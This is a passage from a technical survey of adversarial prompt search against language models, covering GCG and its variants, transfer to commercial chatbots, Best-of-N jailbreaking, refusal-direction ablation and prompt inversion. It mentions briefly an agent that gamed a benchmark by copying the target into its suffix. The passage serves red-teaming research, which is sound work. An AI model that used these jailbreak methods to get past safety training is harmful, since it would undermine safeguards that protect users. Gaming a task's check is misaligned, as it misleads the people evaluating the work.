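The gradient describes what happens when an embedding changes slightly, but swapping a token changes it a lot. Suppose each embedding were a single number z and the loss were (z − 1)². The current token has z = 0, and two candidates have z = 1 and z = 3. The gradient at 0 is −2, so the formula predicts that the first candidate will lower the loss by 2 and the second by 6. The first actually lowers it by 1, and the second raises it by 3. Exact evaluation in step 4 catches this mistake. *GlitchMiner*, a method for finding tokens that models handle badly, instead restricts its search to tokens near the current one, where the estimate is most accurate.

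In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how well the estimate works when searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature in Gemma 2 2B. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that often corresponds to a recognizable topic or word. The researchers drew swaps from the 1,024 tokens ranked best by the gradient and recorded which swaps helped. The helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over these ranks, although the top ranks produced a disproportionate share of the total improvement.

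Among tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, those the gradient ranked higher did help more often. The gradient is therefore useful for discarding most of the vocabulary but poor at choosing among the remaining tokens. It also ranked some helpful tokens too low, mostly punctuation and formatting.

### The budget and what it bought

Zou and colleagues optimized 20 tokens for 500 steps, with k = 256 and B = 512, for a total of 256,000 exact evaluations. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of this length. Even testing every possible swap of one token would take 640,000 evaluations per step, 1,250 times as many as GCG uses.

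The gradients account for little of the computation. Each takes about as much as three forward passes, so 500 of them add the equivalent of 1,500 evaluations, or 0.6% of the total. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's computed gradient with a predicted one. The prediction can be inexact because the final choice still depends on the true loss, but at Zou and colleagues' settings, replacing the gradient could hardly reduce the total computation.

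Their strictest test required the model to output an exact string. They used 100 strings that chat models normally avoid, taken from a collection whose strings average 16 tokens. The 20 optimized tokens formed the whole user prompt, with no request before them.

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% |

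Both models date from 2023. GCG and AutoPrompt ran for the same number of steps and tested the same number of candidates per step, so the large gap between them suggests that considering swaps at every position, as GCG does, matters a great deal. Part of the gap may come from the settings, because if AutoPrompt drew its 512 candidates from a single position's shortlist of 256 tokens, at least half of its evaluations were repeats. PEZ and GBDA optimize continuous quantities instead of swapping tokens.

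### Using a suffix on another model

A suffix found on one model sometimes works on another, so the searcher may not need to run a new search or have white-box access to the second model. To make this more likely, Zou and colleagues summed the losses and gradients from 25 requests and several open models. They added each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. Gradients can be summed across models only if the models have the same vocabulary, since each entry must refer to the same token.

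Zou and colleagues then tried the suffixes on commercial models from 2023. They report success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although their detailed results give 87% on GPT-3.5, 47% on GPT-4, 48% on Claude 1 and 2.1% on Claude 2. The detailed rates count a case as a success if any of several suffixes worked. They are weak evidence about current models. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been more susceptible because Vicuna, one of the models they searched on, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

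More searching didn't always improve transfer. During the first half of one run, the loss on the open models fell and success on other models rose. In the second half, the loss leveled off and success on the other models declined, which suggests that the suffix was becoming too specialized.

### Optimizing mixtures of tokens

Continuous relaxation lets each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens during the search. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. Gradient descent can then adjust all the weights at once. At the end, each position must hold a single token, which creates the same difficulty as rounding a soft prompt.

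Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, address this difficulty throughout the search. After each gradient step, their method moves the weights back to the nearest valid mixture. For example, if a step produces weights of 0.9, 0.35 and −0.05, the nearest valid mixture is 0.775, 0.225 and 0. This tends to make small weights exactly zero. A second correction is meant to concentrate the weights on fewer tokens. In one run, the number of tokens with nonzero weight fell from about 65,000 to 10 per position. After these corrections, the method takes the token with the largest weight at each position, computes the exact loss of the resulting prompt and saves the prompt if it is the best so far.

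Geisler and colleagues found that their method could match GCG's results up to ten times faster. On Vicuna, it succeeded in 87% of cases within 60 seconds, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA, an earlier relaxation method. These times are averages over 25 prompts processed in parallel. GCG ran at only 0.3 steps per second, or about 18 in a minute, so its 83% success rate suggests that the test was easy. The test counted any response without certain refusal phrases as a success.

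Soft-GCG, from *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026), controls the mixture with a temperature. It adds random noise to each token's score, divides by the temperature and converts the results into weights. For example, if there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, and no noise is added, a temperature of 2 gives them weights of 62% and 38%. A temperature of 0.1 gives the first token more than 99.99% of the weight. Gradually lowering the temperature therefore brings the mixture close to a single token before the final rounding.

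Cakar and colleagues report that Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware, and had a higher success rate. But they compared only one suffix per configuration in the main runs, and they too judged success by the absence of refusal phrases. That criterion proved unreliable in a separate experiment in their paper, where GCG suffixes scored 76% on it but 0% according to both classifiers they used as judges. Requests without any suffix scored 39% on the same criterion.

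It is also unclear why Soft-GCG does so much better than GBDA, which uses the same kind of noisy mixture. Gradual cooling may not be the reason, because Geisler and colleagues tried an annealing schedule when they tuned GBDA.

Soft-GCG's success rate fell with model size on Gemma 3, a family of open models that Google released in 2025. It was 58% on the model with one billion parameters, 34% with four billion and 0% with twelve billion. It was 100% on the smallest model, with 270 million, but that model's answers had become incoherent. Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way. The search may also have been too short, since each run on Gemma 3 had 500 steps. Because Gemma's vocabulary has 262,000 tokens, the search must optimize more than five million weights for a 20-token suffix, about eight times as many as for Llama-2.

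### Comparing methods with the same budget

The studies above used different hardware, targets and definitions of success, so their speedups aren't directly comparable. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 search methods on the same task, finding a 15-token suffix that makes a model output ten randomly chosen tokens, with no other request in the prompt. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Each search could use up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, enough for roughly 300,000 forward passes of a seven-billion-parameter model if each pass covers only the suffix and target.

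The task and the common loss exclude techniques that help only with particular kinds of target, and they put some methods at a disadvantage. The random search of Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, for example, normally starts from a carefully designed prompt and tries to make only one chosen token likely. It changes tokens at random and keeps the changes that help, so it needs output probabilities but no gradients.

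| Method | Average loss per target token |
|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM, a GCG variant that rescales gradients | 3.23 |
| GCG | 4.43 |
| Geisler and colleagues' relaxation | 4.44 |
| Universal triggers | 8.23 |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 |
| GBDA | 11.01 |
| PEZ | 11.21 |
| Random search | 12.33 |
| Regularized relaxation | 16.48 |

Guessing evenly among Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.4 per token. Random search reached 9.82 on that model, only slightly better than guessing. GCG's average of 4.43 is much better, but still means a typical probability of only about 1% for each target token. The difficulty varied greatly between models, with GCG reaching 1.78 on Gemma-2-2B but only 7.62 on Qwen-2.5-7B.

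Geisler and colleagues' method did no better than GCG here, despite their reported speedup. This may be because *Claudini* counts arithmetic operations, whereas they measured time, and a graphics processor can perform the same number of operations at very different speeds. Regularized relaxation, which adds a penalty term to this kind of continuous search, did worse than random search.

Several newer methods change individual steps of GCG. MAC, which averages gradients over successive steps, reached an average loss of 3.85, and MC-GCG, which can swap several tokens at once, reached 3.88. But tuning plain GCG's settings over 100 trials lowered its loss to 3.26, nearly matching the best untuned variant. Some published improvements over GCG may therefore come as much from better settings as from a better algorithm. Tuning helped the variants too, and the best of them reached 2.51.

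### Keeping several search paths

GCG's result depends heavily on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it three times from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the strongest activation known from a text collection. Their method, ADAPT, starts with beam search, which repeatedly adds tokens to several partial prompts and keeps the best ones. It then improves the prompts, partly with GCG's swaps, keeping them in separate groups so that one early success doesn't displace all the others. ADAPT produced a higher activation than GCG for 70% of 486 features, even though GCG also had six independent attempts at each.

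In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) divide GCG's usual 500 steps among several searches. They run ten searches of 30 steps, select four of the resulting suffixes and continue each for 50 more steps. They then choose the final suffix from all fourteen. In searches for a single suffix that works with many requests, this method raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.7% to 78.7%.

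The extra paths account for only part of the gain. Xiao and colleagues also changed how they choose suffixes, favoring those with a low loss on many requests and a low average loss on the hardest half. Using the new rule only to select the four suffixes gave 55.0%, and using it only for the final choice gave 65.2%.

They also report that the time fell from 471 to 195 minutes and attribute this to the staged search. But the same number of steps should take about the same amount of computation, so the saving needs another explanation, such as running the short searches in parallel. The preprint still labels the standard deviations in one additional table as placeholders, which is another reason to wait for a replication.

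### Search algorithms written by AI agents

The main purpose of *Claudini* was to have AI agents write better search algorithms. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 received code and results for the existing methods. It then repeatedly wrote a new version, ran it and used the result to plan the next one. The researchers tested the algorithms on random targets that the agent had not seen.

The two best algorithms reached an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned existing method. One of them, v82, reached 0.27 on Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 7.62 for GCG. But v82 did worse than GCG on Llama-2-7B, with a loss of 4.49 compared with 4.15 for GCG and 3.05 for tuned GCG, even though the agent had used that model during development.

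Most of the progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting settings. The v82 algorithm, for example, combines an existing continuous relaxation with the rescaled gradients of another method. When the agent started with only GCG and internet access, its best training loss on Qwen was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection. The new ideas were mostly ways to get a stalled search improving again, such as replacing some tokens at random.

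Developing the algorithm took up to 500 full searches, because the agent ran 100 experiments on five targets each. That much compute makes sense only if people use the algorithm many times. Training a model to propose prompts also requires compute upfront.

An agent based on GPT-5.5 found a much simpler solution within eight attempts. Since the suffix was longer than the target, the agent put the target itself into the starting suffix. The loss on new Qwen targets was 0.04, which corresponds to a typical probability of 96% per token. The researchers excluded this version from the main comparison because it exploited the task and didn't improve the search. But the result shows that suitable prompts existed for these targets, and that GCG had failed to find them with its budget of 10¹⁷ operations.

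## What cheap search successes say about typical difficulty

Deciding whether an eliciting prompt exists is NP-complete in general, yet GCG often finds one after about 256,000 evaluations. The hardness proof relies on specially constructed transformers, but that doesn't explain why trained models are so much easier to search. Working prompts may be so common that almost any search finds one. The target loss may also guide the search toward one. Or the model may already be close to producing the behavior, so the prompt only has to overcome a refusal.

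### A search with no request in the prompt

Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, tested how far a very simple search gets without any meaningful text to build on. They left out the request and optimized all 100 tokens of the user's message, starting from a row of exclamation marks. Their targets were the opening words of 50 responses that developers train models not to give. The search repeats three steps:

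1. Move to the next of the 100 positions, returning to the first after the last.
2. Draw five random tokens from the whole vocabulary and compute the target loss with each one in that position.
3. Keep the best of the five if it lowers the loss. Otherwise leave the prompt as it was.

The search needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients. Its budget of 100,000 loss evaluations allows 20,000 steps, so it tries 1,000 random tokens in each position, about 3% of a 32,000-token vocabulary.

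A model can produce the target's opening words and then refuse to go on, so Rando and Vaiter had another model, Gemma-4-31B, judge the responses that the prompts produced during the search. It scored each response from 1 to 10 on how fully the response showed the unwanted behavior and, separately, on how well it fit the target. A search succeeded if its best response scored 10 on both.

| Model | Success rate | Evaluations per successful search (mean ± standard deviation) | Evaluations per success, including failed searches |
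|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,182 ± 34,573 | about 141,000 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 62% | 33,536 ± 33,548 | about 95,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 38,229 ± 32,729 | about 94,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,272 ± 28,374 | about 29,000 |

The last column counts every failed search as using its full budget, which nearly triples the figure for Gemma. The counts also leave out the work of generating and judging responses, and taking the best response from a whole run gives a lenient judge many chances to make a mistake. But the searches also reached their targets by a stricter measure. The average loss fell close to zero within about 10,000 steps, and the median final output matched the target's wording almost exactly.

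Rando and Vaiter suggest that stronger safety training may explain Gemma's lower success rate. Gemma's large vocabulary may also matter, because the same budget tries only 0.4% of its about 256,000 tokens in each position. Vocabulary size can't be the whole explanation, though, since success rates for Llama 2 and Mistral differ by 28 percentage points even though both have 32,000 tokens.

The resulting prompts look like gibberish, and the models assign them much lower probability than ordinary text. Rando and Vaiter take this as support for their hypothesis that the prompts are "natural backdoors" that arose during training. The support is weak, because almost any string of random tokens is improbable, whether or not it elicits anything.

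### How much a meaningful request helps

For comparison, Rando and Vaiter cite the random search of Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, which succeeded on every target in the same set with far fewer evaluations. That search kept the request, surrounded it with a carefully written template and optimized a suffix of about 20 tokens. Rando and Vaiter left out the request and needed longer prompts, so they tried lengths from 10 to 200 tokens and settled on 100. Prompts of 200 tokens lowered the loss slightly further, but on some models the output matched the target less well.

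The search is much easier when the prompt already contains the request. Suppose the target is "Sure, here is a poem about herring." If the prompt asks for a poem about herring, most of these words are likely once the model begins with "Sure", so the search has to change little more than the first word. Without the request, the search must also find tokens that make the model mention a poem and herring.

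The comparison can't measure how much of the reduction in evaluations comes from the request itself. It changes the request, the template and the prompt's length together, and Rando and Vaiter didn't run a suffix search of their own. The template also took human effort that the number of evaluations doesn't include. Running the same algorithm with a bare request and no template would separate these effects.

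### Density and the cost of guessing

Suppose a searcher draws prompts independently from some distribution, and each has a probability p of working. This p is the density of eliciting prompts under that distribution. The probability that the first success comes at attempt N is (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ · p, so the expected number of attempts is

p + 2(1 − p)p + 3(1 − p)²p + … = 1/p

If one prompt in 10,000 works, about 30,000 random attempts give a 95% chance of finding one. The chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the fraction of prompts that work. This is roughly e^(−pN), which is about 0.05 when pN is 3.

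A high density generally can't explain Rando and Vaiter's results for exact target strings. Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces one output, so the densities of different targets add up to at most 1, provided that no target is the beginning of another. At most 50,000 such targets can therefore have a density of 1/50,000 or more. There are vastly more ordinary sentences than that, so blind guessing would need far more than 50,000 attempts for nearly all of them. Rando and Vaiter's search was typically much faster, and the target loss must account for the difference.

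A high density of working prompts is a better explanation when the searcher keeps the request fixed and accepts any response that complies with it. In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) drew suffixes of up to 30 tokens from GPT-2 without any optimization. A single suffix worked 33% of the time, averaged over six models and 104 requests. Some of these requests might have worked without a suffix, but a success rate this high still means that working prompts were common among those with GPT-2's fluent suffixes. They could be much rarer among prompts with random-token suffixes, so a density is meaningful only for a specified way of drawing prompts.

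The formula also helps interpret the large spread in Rando and Vaiter's search lengths. With independent guessing, the standard deviation is almost equal to the mean even if all targets are equally hard, so a large spread can be due to luck rather than, as they conclude, differences in difficulty between targets. Mistral's results are stronger evidence of such differences. Their standard deviation is about 1.6 times the mean, even though the budget cut off the longest searches, which suggests many easy targets and a few hard ones. Repeating the search several times on each target would separate luck from difficulty.

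### What the loss contributes

A searcher can use the target loss to tell whether swapping a token helped before the whole prompt works. Similarly, a combination lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 100 tries. The target loss is a weaker clue than the clicks because tokens affect one another, so no position can be solved separately.

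Rando and Vaiter's algorithm relies entirely on this clue. It never accepts a worse prompt, never looks ahead, and tests only a small sample of tokens in each position. A search this simple would stall early if most partly successful prompts were dead ends. In the transformers that Yu and colleagues built from logic puzzles, by contrast, one failed clause can ruin the whole answer.

The loss can guide a search even if the final prompt is fragile. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used GCG to find 20-token prompts for 800 target sentences. Removing a single token from a working prompt cut the success rate to below 20%, and removing the punctuation cut it to below 3%. Rando and Vaiter found that their 100-token prompts were less sensitive. At each step, the best of the five new tokens usually left the loss close to its current value. This is a milder test, since the other four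 tokens may have raised the loss much more.

The loss is more useful for some targets than for others. In Cherepanova and Zou's tests, GCG succeeded for 91% of the shortest targets (up to ten tokens) on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates were below 20% and 10%. Longer prompts raised the success rate, from 40% with 20 tokens to 67% with 30 for Wikipedia sentences on Llama-2-7B. Groups of texts that were more predictable to the models were also easier to elicit.

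Predictable targets are easier to elicit because once a prompt has produced the first half of an ordinary sentence, the second half is often likely to follow anyway. Random targets lack this advantage. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes a search that used 256 optimized tokens to produce one chosen 15-digit number, or about 17 prompt tokens per digit. In *Claudini*, where the targets were ten random tokens, random search on Llama-2-7B did hardly better than guessing. The suffixes in *Claudini* had only 15 tokens, so prompt length may partly explain the contrast with Rando and Vaiter's success.

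### When the prompt only has to undo a refusal

A chat model that refuses a request may still be able to answer it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found strong evidence of this in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed steering vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and several token positions, then chose the vector that best controlled refusal on separate examples.

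If r is this vector scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation x means replacing x by

x − (r · x) r

which leaves everything in x except its component along r. When Arditi and colleagues did this at all layers and positions, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding the vector had the opposite effect, and one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga. Refusal thus works somewhat like a switch on top of abilities that remain intact. Arditi and colleagues also found that GCG-style suffixes suppress the refusal direction as the model processes the prompt.

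Later research complicates the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) describes refusal as a set of closely related directions on a curved surface. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the directions for 11 categories of refusal typically have a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between wrongly answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

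Even with several directions, refusal involves only a few of the thousands of dimensions in a model's activations. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues also found in 2025 that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, and that some prompts suppressed refusal even though the model still represented the request as harmful.

But the effect of a simple change to a model's activations may be hard to reproduce with a prompt. Cakar and colleagues changed GCG's objective to search for suffixes that suppress the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B-Chat. After 200 steps, the highest rate of harmful answers to new requests was 9% according to one classifier and 4% according to another. Removing the direction from the activations gave rates of 54% and 62%, respectively. A longer search, or a separate suffix for each request, might have narrowed the gap.

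Undoing a refusal also can't explain why search succeeds on harmless sentences, which models have no reason to refuse. Cherepanova and Zou compared harmful and harmless targets, using 200 of each and no request in the prompt. They counted a search as successful if greedy decoding reproduced the target exactly.

| Model | Toxic sentences | Wikipedia sentences | News headlines | Sentences from work emails |
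|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 77% | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B | 55% | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| Llama-2-13B | 42% | 30% | 13% | 13% |

The toxic sentences were the easiest to elicit, though they should have been the hardest if refusal were the main obstacle. Differences in length and predictability may explain this. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that safety training doesn't carry over to gibberish, which is plausible, since a gibberish prompt contains no recognizable request to refuse. So the refusal explanation fits suffix search, where the prompt contains a request the model could answer. For searches without a request, the guidance from the loss and the model's own fluency explain more.

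### How success grows with the budget

If each independent attempt on one target succeeds with probability p, the probability of failing N times in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially with N. The average failure rate over many targets shrinks much more slowly. In Beetham and colleagues' test, 33% of searches succeeded with one suffix, 60% with ten and 79% with a hundred. If every request had the same 33% chance of success with each suffix, ten suffixes would have been enough for 98%.

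Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured this growth on a larger scale. They sent up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 requests to several commercial and open models, and success kept rising with the number of attempts. For most models, the success rate S approximately followed a power law:

−ln S = a · N^(−b)

If b = 0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts halves −ln S, so a success rate of 50% after 1,000 attempts would rise to 71% after 10,000 and 84% after 100,000. Hughes and colleagues used only the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate after 10,000 text prompts, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts were too low for the models on which attempts eventually succeeded most often.

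Some of this growth comes from sampling more responses rather than from finding better prompts. Hughes and colleagues sampled the models' responses at random, and when they reused a successful prompt, it worked only about 20% of the time. Many of their successes are therefore lucky responses to prompts that usually fail. Repeating the original request unchanged also raised the success rate, although more slowly than varying it.

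Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how exponential progress on each target can produce a power law in the average. The easy targets are solved quickly, and the average then depends on the targets with very small p. They prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the number of targets with densities near p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. For Llama 3 8B, success rose faster than a power law because every request succeeded within the budget, so no group of very hard targets slowed the average.

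The simplest case is a set of targets whose densities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average probability of failing N times is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ dp = 1/(N + 1)

The search succeeds on about 91% of targets within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. Yet the expected number of attempts, averaged over all targets, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, as it is whenever b is 1 or less. In a finite test set the average is finite, but the few hardest targets dominate it. A mean that covers only successful searches, like those in Rando and Vaiter's table, leaves these targets out and depends heavily on the search budget.

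Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the densities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. This gives a success rate of about 1 − c · N^(−α) for large N, where α corresponds to b. They often found values of α below 1. The exponent also determines which search method is better for a given number of attempts. In one comparison, a method with a lower success rate on the first attempt did better than the other by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues caution that α and c describe one combination of requests, search method, model and judge, and may change with any of them.

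A good starting prompt can remove the hard targets from the distribution. According to *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), adding an adversarial prompt made failures fall roughly exponentially with the number of samples on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model. On a stronger model, failures still fell as a power law.

Beetham and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee for sampling many suffixes and keeping the one with the lowest loss. They compare this procedure with an optimal prompter that always picks the best suffix. Their theorem limits the gap between the two to

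KL / (N − 1)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the optimal prompter's choices differ from those of the model that supplies the samples. If there is a single best suffix and the sampling model writes it with probability p, then KL = ln(1/p).

This bound can't be right for the gap in average loss, which is how the paper defines the gap. Suppose p is one in a million, the best suffix has a loss near 0 and all others have a loss of 1. For 1,000 samples, the formula gives a gap of at most 13.8/999, or about 0.014. But 1,000 samples miss the best suffix 99.9% of the time, so the actual gap is about 0.999. The theorem uses a slightly different symbol for the gap, so it may refer to a modified quantity. Sampling eventually approaches the optimum, as Beetham and colleagues conclude, but in this example it takes on the order of 1/p samples, or a million, rather than a small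 multiple of ln(1/p).

### How far the successes generalize

Rando and Vaiter tested only open models of about seven billion parameters and left larger and proprietary models to future work. Size may be an obstacle, since Cakar and colleagues' success rate fell to zero on the largest Gemma 3 model they tested. But in results that Arditi and colleagues compiled for a benchmark of harmful requests, GCG succeeded in 34.5%, 28% and 36% of cases on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and in about 80% on Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion. Success rates differed much more between model families than between sizes, so a result for one family doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

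The targets also make search easier. Most are short, fluent and affirmative, and many studies need the model to produce only the opening of a response. That works if the model already tends to continue the way it began. Success on these targets is much less informative about behaviors that require a long exact output or a sequence of correct decisions, because the model may produce a promising first sentence and still fail to complete the behavior.

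Researchers also have to choose behaviors that they can specify and judge, and benchmarks of harmful requests mostly cover things a model could do if it didn't refuse, so undoing the refusal is enough. A high success rate on them doesn't imply similar success on behaviors that the model rarely or never shows, for which the loss may give no useful guidance. Even within the benchmarks, an average hides the hard cases. Rando and Vaiter's search left 10% to 48% of targets unsolved, depending on the model, and nobody knows whether a better search would solve them or whether no 100-token prompt exists for them.

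## Models trained to produce eliciting prompts

The searches described so far start afresh with each target, so a thousand targets need about a thousand times as much computation as one, even if the prompts that work have a lot in common. *Amortized search* spends most of the computation once, on training a model that proposes prompts for any target, which makes each later search cheap. If training costs T, an ordinary search costs c and a search with the trained model costs a, the training pays for itself after

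N = T / (c − a)

targets. The formula also applies to improving a search algorithm. The AI agent in *Claudini* used up to 500 full searches for development. If its algorithm needed half as much computation per target as the old one (an assumption for illustration), the effort would pay off after 500 / 0.5 = 1,000 targets. When two methods succeed at different rates, c and a should be costs per success, which means dividing each cost by the method's success rate.

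Researchers train some models to reconstruct the particular prompt behind an output, and others to search for any prompt that elicits a target. Reconstruction has only one correct answer, but the language model has already processed that prompt, and the values it computed contain information about the prompt. Someone who wants to elicit a new target string has no such values.

### Recovering the prompt behind an output

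In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reconstructed prompts from the probabilities that Llama-2 7B gives to each of the 32,000 possible next tokens. Even the smallest of these probabilities depend on the earlier text. Replacing one word in a Wikipedia passage with a synonym still changed some of their digits many tokens later.

Their inverter is a version of the language model T5 with 222 million parameters. It receives the logarithms of the 32,000 probabilities, arranged as 42 vectors, and writes a prompt. After training on about 2.3 million instructions, it recovered 26.6% of held-out prompts exactly, and 23.4% when the probabilities came from the chat version of Llama 2. Many other reconstructions were close. For example, it reconstructed a question about the rules of a sit-and-go poker tournament as one about a Texas hold'em tournament. A second inverter, which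 received only the chat model's text, recovered no prompt exactly.

Some services hide the probabilities but let users add a bonus to a token's score. The smallest bonus that makes a token the top choice equals the gap between its log-probability and that of the original top token. Finding this bonus by binary search takes about one query per bit of precision, so finding the gaps for all tokens at 16 bits would take about 512,000 queries.

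The probabilities contain more information than the inverter managed to use. A model computes them from its final hidden state h, a vector of D numbers at the last position, by multiplying h with a vector w for each token. For any two tokens i and j,

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Someone who knows the token vectors and D independent ratios can therefore solve for h. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses this relation to compress the probabilities without losing information.

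The final hidden state, in turn, almost surely identifies the whole prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove this with the same kind of argument that Mishra and colleagues used for steering, applied to the distance between the final states of two prompts. They also prove that training by gradient descent almost surely never makes two of these states equal. They compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two that were the same. A model can be deliberately built to be an exception, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding, so that prompts that differ only in those tokens have the same hidden states.

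In exact arithmetic, then, the inverter's input determined the prompt, and its failures came from the difficulty of recovering the prompt from that input. Anyone can check a proposed prompt by running the model and comparing the final states, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for finding the prompt in this case to future work.

### Why a full set of hidden states makes recovery easy

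The problem is much easier when the hidden states at every position are known, because each state depends only on the tokens up to that point. SipIt, the algorithm that Mishra and colleagues tried on steered activations, can therefore find the prompt one token at a time, using at most T × V tests for T tokens and a vocabulary of V. For twenty tokens in GPT-2, that is about a million tests, compared with about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

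SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses gradients to decide which tokens to test first. On 100 prompts of twenty tokens, it recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Testing tokens in random order also recovered every token but took 3,890 seconds. PEZ, which optimizes the whole prompt at once, recovered no tokens in more than 6,000 seconds. SipIt still works if the states contain errors, provided that each error is less than half the smallest distance between the states of two candidate tokens.

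In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) instead adjust a continuous vector at each position until the model's state matches the observed one, then test the nearest tokens. They exactly recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts from GPT-2 when they considered up to 2,000 nearby tokens, and 97.5% when they considered up to 10,000, about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary. They attribute the improvement to the wider choice of tokens, but they also doubled the number of optimization steps. Their method took 18 to 31 seconds per token, compared with 0.65 seconds for SipIt.

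Even so, moving from a continuous vector to a real token works far better here than it does for soft prompts trained to produce a target string. A real token produced the observed state, so the mismatch is zero exactly at that token's embedding, and the optimizer is moving toward a real token. With a target string, the best vectors may lie anywhere in the embedding space. The algorithm can also detect a wrong token, because the mismatch jumps at that position and stays high at later ones.

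### Models that write text backward

A search for any working prompt can begin with a reverse language model, which predicts each token from the tokens after it. Given a target y, the model writes a text x that might have come before it. Bayes' rule shows what it should aim for:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The first factor on the right measures how well the prompt elicits the target, and the second measures how common the prompt is as text. GCG's target loss includes only the first factor, which helps explain why its prompts tend to look like gibberish.

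Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, compared the two approaches on questions and short factual answers, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained on such pairs. In 371 tests, GCG's ten-token prompts often made the answer more probable than the original question did, but the prompts themselves were very improbable as text. The researchers' own method starts from a question written by a reverse model and proposes small edits, each of which replaces, inserts or deletes a token or two. It accepts an edit with probability

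min(1, r)

where r is the ratio of the new to the old value of p(y | x) · p(x), corrected for how likely the method is to propose the edit and its reversal. An edit with r = 1/3 therefore still has a one-in-three chance, so the search can leave a local optimum. Over many steps, it visits prompts in proportion to p(x | y). Its questions were the most fluent of all the methods compared, and made the answers only slightly less probable than the original questions did. But the method still runs a separate search for each answer, so the reverse model pays for only part of the work in advance.

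Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models*, used a reverse model with 160 million parameters to guide a beam search. The resulting prompts gave toxic statements a higher probability in Pythia-160M than GCG's prompts did, and were more likely than GCG's to also work on Llama 2. Pythia-160M was trained to predict text and not to refuse requests, so text that naturally precedes a toxic statement is a good candidate for a prompt that elicits it.

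A reverse model can be trained from an existing model instead of from random weights. In *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024), an existing model's loss fell quickly when training continued on reversed text, though it stayed higher than the loss on ordinary text. *LEDOM* (2025) gives examples from a model trained entirely in reverse, which could start from a numerical result and write equations that lead to it.

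But what usually precedes a text on the web may differ from what makes a particular model produce it, so other methods learn from the model under test. AmpleGCG (2024) trains a generator on successful suffixes found during many GCG runs, so training it also requires the compute for those runs. AdvPrompter (2024) alternates between searching for readable suffixes that lower the target loss and training its generator on them. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to elicit any harmful reply, rather than a specified one.

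### Investigator agents

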